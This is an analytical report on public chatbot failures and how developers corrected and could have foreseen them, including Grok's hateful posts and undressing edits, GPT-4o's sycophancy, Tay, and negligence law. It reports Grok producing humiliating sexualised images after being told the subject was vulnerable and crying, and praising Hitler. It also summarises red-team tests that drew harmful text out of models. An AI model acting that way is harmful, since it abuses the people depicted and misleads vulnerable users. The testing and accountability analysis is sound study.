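| Correction | Rough time needed | What it changes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting posts | Minutes per post | Copies on the developer's own service | The chatbot can write the same thing again |
| Suspending the chatbot | Minutes | All output | Harmless users lose the service too |
| Editing the prompt | Minutes | Instructions in every new conversation | The model keeps its tendencies |
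| Adding an output classifier | Hours to weeks | Which drafts get out | It misses what it was not built to recognise |
| Restoring an earlier model | About a day for GPT-4o | All trained behaviour | Improvements disappear and old faults return |
| Retraining | Weeks | Trained behaviour | It can introduce new faults |
| Restricting by payment, age or place | Hours to days | Who can use a feature | Everyone still admitted gets the same output |

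OpenAI documented the day it took to restore GPT-4o. Most of the other times are estimates.

A company can delete harmful posts only after someone finds them. X told the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that by March 6, 2026 it had removed 126 posts with child abuse material or intimate images made without consent, based on reports from users in Canada. xAI could not give a comparable figure for Grok's own app and website because it had no reliable way of counting such images. Without such a count, a company will struggle to show that a correction has reduced the problem. Deletion also destroys evidence, which is one reason outsiders can't reconstruct what Grok posted in July 2025.

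Editing a prompt is a fast fix because it requires no retraining and takes effect in the next conversation. But the fix is fragile, since the model still has the tendency that caused the trouble and the new line covers only the situations its author thought of. For example, xAI addressed the surname problem by instructing Grok not to search for its identity. Willison (2025) noted that xAI later added the words "even when asked" to that instruction, presumably because users could still get Grok to search by telling it to. A later edit or old code can also bring back what the first edit removed.

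Restoring an earlier model is more thorough. Training spreads a model's behaviour across billions of internal settings, and a developer can't easily pick out the ones responsible for flattery. Replacing them all removes the fault and any unnoticed side effects, but also whatever the update had improved. When OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update in April 2025, it also lost the update's fresher data. The older model had faults too, including a tendency to endorse delusions. Restoring an older model also helps only if the model caused the failure. If xAI's account of July 2025 is right, restoring an earlier Grok would have changed little, because that model would have received the same old instructions.

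OpenAI sensibly combined the two methods, using a prompt edit to limit the damage until it could restore the old model.

Retraining has produced the largest documented improvement of any correction. In the test by Moore and colleagues, endorsements of delusions almost disappeared between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, but this took more than a year and did not fix the weakness in long conversations.

Restricting access changes who can get a chatbot's output but not the output itself, as Futurism noted of the January 2026 paywall. Restricting by location leaves a similar gap. According to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, X blocked edited photographs of real people in revealing clothing worldwide, but blocked newly generated images of that kind only where they were illegal. Restricting by age requires the company to know how old its users are, and even a product meant for children needs its own filters.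 NCOSE (2026), an American group that campaigns against sexual exploitation, said its researchers had got sexually explicit conversations out of "Good Rudi", a Grok character for children. This was the group's own test, and the finding concerns a single character.

### Grok's image editing after the January restrictions

On January 14, 2026, X announced that nobody could use the public @Grok account to put real people in revealing clothing. Nine Reuters reporters in the United States and Britain, six men and three women, then tested the Grok chatbot itself. According to The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent*, they uploaded photographs of themselves and one another fully clothed and asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions, using invented stories in which the person pictured had not consented. In one story, a reporter told Grok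 that a colleague had been abused as a child and that the pictures were meant to embarrass him. Grok produced the pictures and continued after being told that the colleague was crying.

Between January 14 and 16, Grok complied with 45 of 55 image requests from Reuters reporters (82 percent). In 31 of those 45 cases, the reporters had warned it that the person was especially vulnerable, and in 17 they had said that the images would be used to degrade the person. On January 27 and 28, it complied with 29 of 43 requests (67 percent). Reuters could not tell whether xAI had changed anything in between. The samples are too small to settle the question, since chance alone would produce a gap that large at least one time in ten.

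Some of the 24 failed requests may have failed for reasons other than a filter. Grok sometimes didn't answer, returned a generic error or drew a different person. It called the request inappropriate in only seven cases, according to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused every identical or nearly identical request, so a stricter filter was possible. Reuters did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex, so its figures don't show how Grok would have handled those requests.

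Other journalists found different gaps. In mid-January, Guardian reporters uploaded photographs of clothed women to the Grok Imagine app and got short videos of the women undressing, which they could post on X with no sign of moderation, according to LiFO's *Το X επιτρέπει ακόμη την ανάρτηση σεξουαλικού περιεχομένου*. In a test reported in February, a Verge journalist found that Grok readily undressed him. It did so for free, and the website didn't require an account, according to Newsit's *Το Grok συνεχίζει να δημιουργεί AI σεξουαλικές φωτογραφίες πραγματικών προσώπων και παιδιών*. By then Grok seemed to have mostly stopped making nearly nude pictures of women. Most of the victims in January had been women, and xAI may have fitted its filter to their complaints instead of to undressing in general.

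| Test or count | Period (2026) | What was examined | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | January 13–14 | Images posted by @Grok | Minimal attire in under 10%, down from about half |
| Reuters, first batch | January 14–16 | 55 requests to the chatbot | 45 sexualised images (82%) |
| The Guardian | Mid-January | Grok Imagine app | Undressing videos that could be posted on X |
| Reuters, second batch | January 27–28 | 43 requests to the chatbot | 29 sexualised images (67%) |
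| The Verge | Reported in February | One man's photographs | Undressed him, with rare resistance |
| NBC News | Mid-March to mid-April | Public posts on X | Dozens of sexual images and videos of real people |

The low figure for @Grok and the high ones from Reuters are compatible, because AI Forensics looked at what users got from the public account, while the reporters deliberately asked the private chatbot for abusive pictures. Reuters also observed that the public account was no longer producing such pictures in large numbers. That was a real improvement where it mattered most, since the victims' own followers could see the pictures posted there.

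NBC's reporters, whose count NCOSE quotes, found dozens of posts in a month, so some of the material was still reaching X in spring. That is far fewer than the 1.8 million images in nine days that Conger and colleagues estimated, but the reporters counted only what they could find and did not estimate a total. By March 19, xAI had also put Grok Imagine behind a subscription in the app and on the website. In June, Wired reported that people were still using Grok to make and host sexual deepfakes.

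The same month, the Canadian commissioner found that X and xAI had deployed several layers of safeguards but had not shown that they worked, so he left the complaint unresolved. xAI told his office that it had extended its safeguards to the app and website by January 14. If so, those safeguards let through most of the requests that Reuters made over the next two weeks.

### Hateful content after July 2025

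No outside test compares how Grok handled hateful requests before and after xAI's repairs of July 2025. The closest is an index by the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), whose researchers began testing in August, the month after Grok praised Hitler. ADL's *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026) evaluated more than 25,000 exchanges with six models, using survey questions, open-ended prompts, longer conversations, requests to summarise documents, and images. In one test, researchers gave the models an article denying the Holocaust and asked for talking points to support it. A model scored well if it refused and explained why.

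JNS's *‘Early enough’ to stop artificial intelligence from having social media’s Jew-hatred problem* gives the overall scores out of 100:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude | 80 |
| ChatGPT | 57 |
| DeepSeek | 50 |
| Gemini | 49 |
| Llama | 31 |
| Grok | 21 |

The score measures how well a model recognises and rebuts hateful ideas, so a 21 suggests that xAI's correction was narrow, not that Grok was again praising Hitler unprompted. The company had promised to block hate speech before Grok posts it on X, which does little for a user who privately asks for a summary of a conspiracy theory. According to Jewish Insider's *ADL rates Anthropic’s Claude best AI model at detecting antisemitism* (2026), the tests were designed to reflect ordinary users, not bad actors, so they also show little about how Grok would respond to a thread full of neo-Nazis.

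Part of the index depends on when hostility to Zionism counts as antisemitic, which people dispute. The models did better on older stereotypes, such as the claim that Jews control the media, and worst on extremist material. On average they answered survey questions best and handled document summaries worst, which fits the finding by Chu and colleagues that models often fail to detect harmful material inside an innocent task. A low score also doesn't mean that a model is generally permissive. Llama scored 31, yet Al Hasan and Biswas found that one version refused harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people. The two studies may have used different versions, but a developer's filters can evidently block harmless prompts while still letting harmful ones through.

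The ADL later tested chatbots in Persian, using a sample of 800 responses from four platforms (Кенер, 2026, *Чат-боты с ИИ не могут выявить антисемитизм на фарси*). Every chatbot was worse at identifying and rejecting antisemitism in Persian than in English, according to The Jerusalem Post's *ADL*. Developers therefore can't assume that a correction checked only in English works in other languages. Some of Grok's worst abuse in July 2025 was in Polish and Turkish.

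In *HarmProfile*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected about 80,000 harmful texts from 23 leading models without using jailbreaks. They gave each model a plausible technical task, such as evaluating a hate-speech detector, that required it to write its own test cases. Every model wrote harmful material in all 15 categories. Some readers will not count all of this as failure, because writing examples for a hate-speech detector can be legitimate work. The study still shows that safety training had left the models able to write such material. Harmfulness varied by subject. GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, scored 0.91 out of 1 on financial scams and 0.47 on dehumanising language.

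In one experiment, Ma and colleagues had DeepSeek-V4-Flash write more than 5,000 hateful texts about protected groups. New topics became rare after about 3,000 texts, but when the researchers had another model suggest 100 topics that had not come up, DeepSeek wrote about all of them. A red team may likewise stop finding new failures only because it has exhausted its own search method, so a lack of new findings does not show that a developer has finished fixing the problem.

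### Controls before release

Developers can also catch a bad change before the public sees it. They can have someone other than the author review each prompt edit, and they can run regression tests after every update. They can release the update to a small share of users first and give a named person the authority to stop it. They can also publish their prompts and a log of changes so that outsiders can spot problems the company missed.

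The earlier cases show the limits of each of these measures. A second reader could have stopped the February 2025 prompt edit that protected Musk and Trump, but a rule about prompt edits would not necessarily cover the code that added old instructions to Grok's input in July. OpenAI ran a small trial release before its sycophantic update, and testers had doubts, but no one was prepared to delay the launch.

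In its longer account of the episode, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the test scores looked good, and to let volunteers try some updates early. Its published safety results show which tests it chose to report, but not which launches it stopped or whether a tester objected. Anthropic's published prompts likewise don't show who approved a change.

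xAI made three promises in May 2025, after Grok's posts about South Africa. It would publish Grok's prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review, and set up a monitoring team working around the clock.

xAI only partly kept its promise to publish Grok's instructions, because the public copy didn't contain the ones it blamed for the July posts. Outsiders can't check whether it kept its promise to review changes to the instructions. The line about political incorrectness may well have passed a review, since xAI published it and later restored it. xAI also promised a monitoring team. One may have existed, but hours passed in July between xAI noticing the posts and disabling Grok, which was too slow to prevent international headlines.

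In July 2025 xAI promised new "pre-release processes". A year later it described a similar measure to Canada's privacy commissioner. IAPP's *OPC finds Grok chatbot and deepfakes violated Canada's privacy law* lists among xAI's safeguards a process for "anticipating and mitigating privacy issues" with image tools and other new products. Whatever xAI introduced in 2025 evidently did not stop it from launching a button for editing other people's photographs in December of that year.

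This time the corrections will get some outside checking. BetaKit's *Elon Musk's X continues to violate Canadian privacy law with Grok deepfakes* reports that xAI refused to suspend Grok Imagine while its safeguards remained unproven, and the privacy commissioner can't force it to. But the company agreed to send him quarterly reports and independent audits, with evidence that the safeguards work, until the problem is resolved.

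European audits have been less useful for this purpose. Scott and Jahangir (2026) found in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that many auditors declined to assess areas that regulators were already investigating, saying that the regulators had better information. X's own report described synthetic intimate imagery mostly as something people make elsewhere, even though X was under investigation over such images made by Grok.

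### What companies concede when they explain a failure

Each company's explanation for a failure also implies a gap in its controls. When xAI blamed a single employee in February 2025, it conceded that one person could change a public product's instructions without anyone else's approval. When it blamed old code in July, it conceded that nobody had checked the complete text the model received. Meta said the examples in its chatbot rules were erroneous, which means that senior staff approved rules for talking to children without noticing what they permitted.

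Companies have blamed users more often than anything else. Microsoft did so at first with Tay, Musk did after the Hitler posts, and xAI cited "adversarial users" in January 2026. Users did provoke Grok and request the pictures, but a company that offers this as the whole explanation concedes that its filters depended on people behaving well. X and xAI took the argument furthest in Canada, saying that users "bear primary responsibility" for what they generate. The commissioner answered that the companies had built the tool, hosted it and made it available as part of their business.

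How a company corrects a failure is often more informative than how it explains it. In January 2026, xAI went beyond banning offenders and restricted what @Grok would draw, which would have been unnecessary if users had been the whole problem.

OpenAI conceded the most when it explained its sycophantic update. It said that it had not tested for sycophancy and had overruled its testers' impressions, accepting that its own decisions were at fault. Microsoft came close with Bing when it admitted that it had not fully envisioned people chatting for entertainment. When a developer says what it failed to test, outsiders can run the missing test themselves, as Moore and colleagues later did with chatbots' responses to delusions.

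## Could the developers have seen it coming?

Companies have blamed these failures on a missed test, old code or hostile users. Whether these explanations excuse them depends on what they could reasonably have known beforehand, which differs from case to case. xAI, for example, had a specific warning that Grok would undress women in photographs, and a much vaguer one that it would praise Hitler.

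### Software that learns from strangers

Miller and colleagues wrote about Tay, but they meant their argument to cover all "learning software", which they define as software that changes its own program in response to its interactions. They claim that anyone who releases such software to the public owes more care than the maker of an ordinary program.

Their main reason is that nobody on the development team can be sure what learning software will do next or repair it quickly, because it keeps changing after release and its neural network is hard to interpret. An ordinary program stops changing when its developer releases it, so someone on the team can usually trace an error to the code and correct it. They argue that Microsoft should have expected Tay to do something unanticipated, even though it may not have anticipated the particular attack. They also reject ignorance as an excuse, and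 in 2008 had already called ignorance of a program's eventual behaviour "itself an ethical lapse".

They also object that Microsoft was experimenting on people who had not volunteered. A university ethics board would probably have stopped the project. They compare the project with a fatal Tesla Autopilot crash in which the car's driver had chosen to use the system but the driver of the truck it hit had not. Like the truck driver, the women whose photographs Grok edited had not agreed to take part.

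Miller and colleagues therefore want developers to control what such software first learns from, to be open about what they don't know, and to do more testing and filtering than ordinary software needs. They also want regulation, including something like ethics boards. In Tay's case, they would have had people check its tweets before the public saw them, at least on the first day. The attackers would then not have known whether they were succeeding. At Tay's rate of about 100 tweets a minute, checking would have taken eight or nine people, each reading a tweet every five seconds. Microsoft could have afforded that, although the delay might have spoiled the conversation.

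Grok and ChatGPT don't fit the definition. The model behind Grok did not change as it talked to people on July 8, 2025; only its input did. Part of the argument still applies, because that model is also hard to interpret and its replies also depend on what strangers write. Some of what they write can affect later conversations too, as when Grok 4 found the "MechaHitler" meme on the web and gave it as its surname. OpenAI came closer to Microsoft's experiment when it trained GPT-4o partly on users' ratings, since the public was slowly shaping the model, but OpenAI could test each version before releasing it.

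The duty to test is easier to meet with a fixed model than with a bot that keeps changing, because the developer can run the same hostile thread through the old and new versions as often as it likes. Microsoft could not do this with its bot in 2016, so a developer that skips this check has less of an excuse than Microsoft had.

The argument that developers must expect the unexpected has a weakness, because it makes every harm foreseeable, including harms that nobody could have tested for. It supports general precautions, such as human review or a plan for a quick shutdown, but showing that a developer should have tested for hateful posts in particular takes more specific evidence.

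### What developers had to go on

By 2025, developers knew from Tay that people would goad a public chatbot, and from Bing that a model tends to match the tone of the people talking to it. These precedents involved other companies and other technology, so they were more a reason to test for similar problems than to predict them. Grok's own record was a closer precedent. It had cast doubt on the Holocaust in May 2025, and it repeated stereotypes about Jewish film executives the weekend before it praised Hitler. The photo-editing craze had an even closer precedent, because the same account had already been doing the same thing for months.

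Published experiments help show that the harm was foreseeable only if they appeared before July 2025. Deshpande and colleagues showed in 2023 that a few words in the system prompt could make ChatGPT abusive, so xAI had two years to learn of it. Research on emergent misalignment also predates July 2025, but it mostly concerns training on bad examples, whereas xAI blamed the prompt. The GrokSet study and the New York Times' tests of old prompts came too late to have informed xAI.

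A developer also has notice of a behaviour when its own instruction calls for it. xAI told Grok not to be afraid to offend people, so it intended some replies to offend, though it couldn't be sure who would take offence or how badly. Grok went on to praise Hitler, which a comedian given the same instruction would not usually do, and xAI may have trusted Grok's training to prevent it. The wording gave xAI a clear reason to check whether that training was strong enough, but it doesn't show that anyone at the company expected the result. This argument doesn't apply to OpenAI in the case of sycophancy, because OpenAI's written rules prohibited the model from flattering users.

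### What companies tell investors

Companies that file reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. A company that has warned investors of a harm can hardly claim later that the harm was unforeseeable.

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) examines how often such warnings exist. It uses 9,001 AI incidents since 2016 from three public databases and 18,229 filings from 328 companies. A language model sorted the incidents and the relevant passages in the filings into the same 24 types of risk, and its labels agreed closely with a person's on two samples of 100. For 1,901 of the incidents, a company involved had filed reports both before and after.

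| Was the type of risk in the company's filings? | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither | 950 | 50.0% |

Companies had named the type of harm in advance in about 45 percent of cases. Their filings from before or after the event covered 67 percent of system failures, such as errors and security holes, but only 2 percent of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. For discrimination and toxic content aimed at groups, the share of cases missing from both filings fell from 85 percent before 2024 to 3 percent since.

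The recent figure doesn't establish that large companies now foresee hateful output, because many of the warnings are extremely general. In a model's check of 94 of the matched incidents, the filing described the right kind of harm in 89, but only in general terms in 43 of those. For example, the researchers matched Microsoft's statement that "AI algorithms may be flawed" to a failure of Bing's chatbot in long conversations. That statement would cover almost any failure, so an engineer couldn't use it to decide what to test.

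Companies also rarely seem to write these warnings in response to their own experience. Of 972 cases in which a company disclosed a type of risk for the first time, only 6 percent came within a year of a similar incident at that company. Most companies added AI risks around the same time, after the release of ChatGPT.

A company that leaves a harm out of its filings may still know about it and consider it too small to matter to investors. Allmendinger and colleagues found that Meta's filings mostly left out the risks of people relying on its chatbots or using them unsafely, yet its internal standards covered romantic conversations with children in detail.

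The study leaves out private companies, including OpenAI and X. xAI was not part of a company that files such reports until February 2026, when it was bought by SpaceX, which was preparing to sell shares to the public. SpaceX warns in its prospectus, the *S-1/A*, that it "may not be able to identify or resolve all AI-related issues" before they arise. PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's 'spicy' mode as a risk* quotes a passage that names the "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes, and Gizmodo's *MechaHitler Is SpaceX's Problem Now* reports that the company linked them to possible "nonconsensual or exploitative imagery". Satter, Wang and Dastin of Reuters report that SpaceX also warned it could lose access to some markets because of investigations into such images.

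Those warnings are specific, but they came after the images, so they can't show what xAI knew in December 2025. *SpaceX Warns Probes Into xAI Could Limit Market Access*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, also points out that listing a risk doesn't mean a company thinks it likely. The warnings would count heavily against SpaceX if the same modes caused the same harm again. xAI's own privacy assessment remains much better evidence for the period before the craze.

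### Reasons to doubt that the harms were foreseeable

Developers can often predict which way a new instruction will push a model, but not how far, as Grok's uneven political shift in July 2025 showed. That uncertainty only partly excuses xAI, because a developer that can't predict a prompt's effects from its wording can still test it.

Hostile users make prediction harder still. They need to find only one weakness, they can spend hours looking for it, and they share what works. After Tay, every developer could expect them to try but could not predict which method would succeed. That uncertainty is a good defence when a user disguised a request in a way no tester had thought of, but a poor one when the user openly asked the chatbot to put a woman in a bikini.

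A developer can't weigh the risks of a change it makes by accident. If xAI's account is true, nobody there decided on July 7 to tell Grok to mirror the tone of neo-Nazis. But a company can still check the complete text that reaches its model after each update. xAI had particular reason to do so, since it had already blamed unapproved edits to Grok's prompt for problems in February and May.

Critics most often overlook the counterargument that developers frequently loosen filters, usually without serious harm. Meta dropped Llama 2's old system prompt, and Microsoft raised the limit on Bing's conversations from 5 exchanges to 30, and neither change appears to have caused serious harm. Nobody has counted such changes, so the share that end badly is unknown.

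To judge how much a warning should have told developers, we also need to know how often similar warnings came before harmless changes. Suppose, with invented figures, that developers loosen 100 filters and 5 of the changes cause serious harm. Someone had voiced unease before 4 of the 5 harmful changes and 38 of the 95 harmless ones. If we looked only at the failures, we would conclude that developers ignored warnings in 80 percent of cases. But only 4 of the 42 warnings (less than 10 percent) preceded serious harm, so a developer who heard one would be right to think that such harm would probably not follow. A warning that the same product is already causing the same harm is far more informative than general unease.

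### Hindsight bias

People who know how something turned out tend to think it was more predictable than it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured this tendency in three experiments with Israeli students (*Hindsight ≠ foresight*, 2003, a reprint of a 1975 paper).

In the first experiment, the students read a short account of an unfamiliar event, such as Britain's war with the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. Some read only the account. Others also read a final sentence saying which outcome had occurred, and for three groups out of four that sentence was false. Those who read only the account gave a British victory a 34 percent chance on average, while those told that Britain had won gave it 57 percent. In all 24 of Fischhoff's comparisons, students rated an outcome as more likely when they had been told it happened. The average increase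 was 10.8 percentage points, which roughly doubled the odds.

Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. Students who believed that Britain had won thought it highly relevant that British officers had learned caution from early defeats, while those who believed that the Gurkhas had won thought it much less relevant. Similarly, the words "politically incorrect" may stand out in Grok's prompt mainly because of what Grok did next, and xAI itself blamed other lines of the prompt.

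Trying to ignore the outcome hardly helped. In the second experiment, Fischhoff asked students to answer as they would have if they had not known what happened, and the average increase was still 9.2 points. In the third, he asked them to guess how other students, who did not know, had answered, and the increase was 8.7 points. Anyone who judges a developer's decision after a scandal faces much the same task.

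FORRT's replication database entry, *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, lists three attempts by other researchers to repeat the work. One, which repeated the second experiment with 890 people, succeeded, and the other two failed. Researchers generally treat hindsight bias as real, and *Looking Backward and Forward on Hindsight Bias* (Bernstein, Aßfalg and colleagues, 2016) includes legal decisions and medical diagnoses among the judgments it affects.

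If knowing the outcome does double the odds, someone who would have given hateful posts a 10 percent chance beforehand would say about 18 percent afterwards. That could change a close verdict, but it would not make a remote possibility look certain. Hindsight bias also matters less where people wrote down their concerns at the time, because later knowledge cannot alter the record. In May 2025, for example, 404 Media described Grok undressing women. The doubts of OpenAI's testers are weaker evidence, since outsiders know of them only from OpenAI's later account. In the days before Grok praised Hitler, users mostly complained about its politics.

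Fischhoff concluded that some failures are inevitable when information is limited, and that it is unfair to condemn the decision-makers without also improving the system they worked in. For chatbots, this means that developers may deserve some leniency for a first failure, but they deserve much less for a second one of the same kind.

### If nobody could have known, is anybody responsible?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that sometimes nobody can fairly be held responsible for harm done by a machine that learns while in use. We normally blame people only for what they could foresee and control, and neither the maker nor the operator can fully foresee or control what such a machine does. Matthias thought that society would have to give up these machines or accept this gap in responsibility.

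Miller and colleagues' view of ignorance is also a reply to the argument that no one is responsible for what an unpredictable machine does. Even if developers can't foresee what a machine will do, they can foresee that they won't be able to predict it, and they still choose to release it. Sven Nyholm (2018) replied that people usually set such machines' goals and supervise them, with the power to change or stop them, so those people are responsible. Daniel Tigard (2021) denied that there is a responsibility gap at all, because we can still demand explanations from the people behind a machine and hold them to account for how they respond.

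Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci (2021) took a middle position on responsibility gaps. They accept that the gaps exist but distinguish several kinds, including one in blame and one in public accountability. Grok's case fits the second. People wrote its instructions, and other people wrote the code that added them, so someone could in principle have foreseen the danger, but the public can't find out who they were or what they checked. Because this gap comes from missing information and not from the nature of the machine, xAI could close it by publishing its records.

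Matthias's argument fits Tay best because Tay learned while in use, but its worst posts came partly from a repeat function that someone had programmed. In the later cases, people chose a reward signal, approved a rule or added a button.

### How many tests would have been enough?

A developer can foresee a harm by reasoning about it or by running tests until it happens. How many tests this takes depends on how rare the harm is. Let p be the fraction of replies that are harmful. One randomly chosen reply is harmless with probability 1 − p, so n independent replies are all harmless with probability (1 − p)^n, and

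P(at least one harmful reply) = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

If 0.2 percent of replies are harmful, 100 tests have an 18 percent chance of finding one, 500 have a 63 percent chance, and 1,500 have about a 95 percent chance. A chatbot that writes a million replies a day produces 1,500 in little more than two minutes, so most of the effort goes into judging them. If the program that judges them detects only 80 percent of the harmful ones, the developer needs about 1,870 tests for the same 95 percent chance. If the program can't detect antisemitic hints at all, running more tests won't reveal them.

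A developer can't tell from one harmful reply that a change made the chatbot worse, because the old version may have produced some too. If the rate of harmful replies rose from 0.1 percent to 0.2 percent, the developer would need about 23,500 replies from each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. A large company could still afford that test, but it would take longer than a quick check.

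These figures hold only if the tests resemble real use. Suppose that 1 percent of a chatbot's conversations are hostile, that 20 percent of its replies in them are harmful, and that its other replies are all harmless. The overall rate of harmful replies is again 0.2 percent, but the developer needs far fewer tests to find one if it tests hostile conversations than if it samples from all conversations.

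| Test set (invented figures) | Harmful share | Tests for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic mix of conversations | 0.2% | About 1,500 |
| Hostile threads only | 20% | 14 |
| Ordinary questions only | 0% | No number is enough |

Testing on hostile threads also makes it easier to compare versions. If the change had doubled the harmful share of replies in those threads from 10 to 20 percent, about 200 replies from each version would be enough to detect the difference. Precedents are therefore useful even when they don't allow a prediction, because a developer that remembers Tay knows to start with hostile threads.

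In OpenAI's own results, GPT-4o passed all the single-question tests on self-harm but failed 26.5 percent of those with several turns. At that rate, ten of the longer conversations would have had a 95 percent chance of revealing the problem. More single questions would probably have revealed little.

Tests on recorded threads will tend to underestimate the danger of live ones. On X, people see what Grok wrote, change their next request and invite others to join in, so the share of harmful replies can rise after release. Such tests can still identify a chatbot that fails at the first provocation. xAI evidently had the means to run them, since it says it simulated the July threads afterwards.

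### The same four questions for every case

Four questions emerge from the arguments on both sides. Did people already know of this kind of harm? Was the change or launch likely to increase it? Could the developer have easily tested for it? Did the developer ignore a warning? The table relies on court filings and companies' own accounts where no better source exists.

| Case | Harm already known? | Likely to increase it? | Cheap test? | Warning ignored? | Foreseeable? |
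|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay | Partly | Yes | Yes, hostile testers | Only general ones | Probably |
| Lee Luda | Yes, for private data | Yes | Yes, a search for addresses and phone numbers | None known | Yes, for the leaks |
| Bing's Sydney | Partly | Yes, with unlimited chats | Yes, long chats | A tester's complaint, overlooked | Probably |
| DPD | Yes | Unclear | Yes, a few rude requests | None known | Yes, but the harm was slight |
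| GPT-4o's sycophancy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, though a vague one | Yes |
| OpenAI's self-harm rules | Yes | Disputed | Yes, long chats | None known before launch | Unclear |
| Meta's chatbot rules | Yes | Yes | Yes, testers posing as teenagers | Yes, according to court documents | Yes |
| Grok's hateful posts | Yes | Yes | Yes, hostile threads | Partly | Yes in kind, but not in severity |
| Grok's edited photographs | Yes | Yes | Yes, a single request | Yes, repeatedly | Yes |

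The photographs are the clearest case of foreseeable harm because Grok was already undressing women in photographs when X put an editing button on other people's pictures. A tester could have confirmed the problem with one photograph and a one-sentence prompt. xAI could not easily have predicted the scale of the abuse, since publicity contributed a good deal to it. But the company knew that the feature published its results to a very large audience, so it could not assume that the abuse would stay rare.

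The case that Meta could have foreseen the harm is nearly as strong, if the messages New Mexico chose to file are representative. More than a year before the public learned of the rules, Meta staff objected to romantic chatbots that played minors.

OpenAI knew about the risk of sycophancy and had just begun rewarding replies that users liked. The testers' unease was vague and, on its own, not a strong reason to stop, since such unease must often come to nothing. But combined with the new reward, it should at least have prompted OpenAI to measure sycophancy before the release.

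xAI could have foreseen that both the prompt line about political incorrectness and the code update could lead Grok to post hateful content of some kind, but probably not that the chatbot would call itself MechaHitler. xAI deliberately published the prompt line, and a careful developer would have tested it on hostile threads first. Such a test might have found only a few ugly replies, since the worst posts appeared after the code update. xAI says the update was an accident, so its fault there would be a failure to check rather than a bad decision.

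Microsoft deserves more leniency for Tay than for Sydney. In 2016 there were few close precedents. Miller and colleagues cite Google's photo software, which had labelled pictures of Black people as gorillas in 2015, but that was an image-recognition error and involved no hostile users. By 2023 Microsoft had its experience with Tay and, apparently, a customer's complaint about the chatbot it was about to launch.

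OpenAI's rules on self-harm are the hardest to judge. The company wrote them with suicidal users in mind, but it is unclear whether telling the model to stay in the conversation made dangerous replies more likely. If OpenAI had results from long test conversations before it launched GPT-4o in May 2024, they could show whether the company already knew that the model's refusals weakened as a conversation went on.

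## What do courts and regulators treat as foreseeable?

No American court appears to have decided whether a developer should have foreseen the harm that followed when it loosened a chatbot's filters. The most important ruling so far, from May 2025, only allowed a case to proceed, and the parties later settled. The European Union requires the largest platforms to look for such dangers in advance, and a platform that fails to do so can break the law even if nobody can prove an injury.

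### Where foreseeability enters a lawsuit

A person who sues a developer for negligence must prove that the developer owed them a duty of care, that it was careless, and that its carelessness caused their injury. Foreseeability matters to all three. Courts usually look for a foreseeable risk before they impose a duty, and they judge carelessness partly by how likely and how serious the harm looked beforehand. Even a careless developer is normally liable only for the kind of harm whose risk made its conduct careless.

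In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed the test for carelessness as an inequality. A defendant is negligent if it skipped a precaution whose burden, B, was smaller than the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

B < P × L.

Suppose a test on hostile threads costs $20,000 and would prevent a 1 percent chance of $10 million in harm. The expected loss is $100,000, so skipping the test is negligent. If the chance were 0.1 percent, the expected loss would be $10,000 and the developer could reasonably skip the test, although the harm would be just as easy to imagine. Courts rarely have such numbers, but the formula shows why a developer can foresee a harm and still not be negligent.

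Claims about a defective design, in their strict form, don't depend on carelessness. The plaintiff can argue that a product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in a reasonably foreseeable way, or that the risks of its design outweighed the benefits. According to a guide for defence lawyers on Mondaq, a legal publishing site, these claims are likely to depend on evidence that a safer design was feasible. That could help someone suing over a loosened filter, since the developer had already built and run a stricter version. The developer could reply that the stricter version had other drawbacks, such as refusing harmless questions, as Llama 2 did.

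In a failure-to-warn claim, the plaintiff must show that the developer knew or could have known about the risk at the time, and that a warning would have changed what happened.

Actual knowledge is harder to prove than foreseeability because it depends on what a company knew rather than what it should have known. Neither establishes causation, because even if a developer foresaw that its chatbot could encourage a suicide, a particular user may have died for other reasons.

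Causation can also differ between two victims of the same events. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself in August 2025, and both estates sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had fed his delusions. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that a federal judge let Soelberg's estate's case continue alongside his mother's in April 2026. The judge wrote that whether the chatbot caused the mother's death was "not necessarily coextensive" with whether it caused the son's suicide. The ruling was procedural and did not decide either question.

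### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character Technologies runs an app on which people talk to chatbots that play characters. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old, became attached to one that imitated a *Game of Thrones* character, and he killed himself in February 2024 moments after messaging it. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google, which had worked closely with them. The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, and in deciding such a request a judge has to assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true.

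In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida found that the defendants had a duty of care. Under Florida law, a duty arises "whenever a human endeavor creates a generalized and foreseeable risk of harming others", provided that the defendant can control the risk. Garcia had alleged at length that the defendants knew the app's dangers, and they had released it anyway. The court rejected her narrower argument that the company had a duty because it controlled an app aimed at minors. She cited no authority for that argument, and the Florida cases on preventing suicide concern physical custody, as when a hospital confines a patient.

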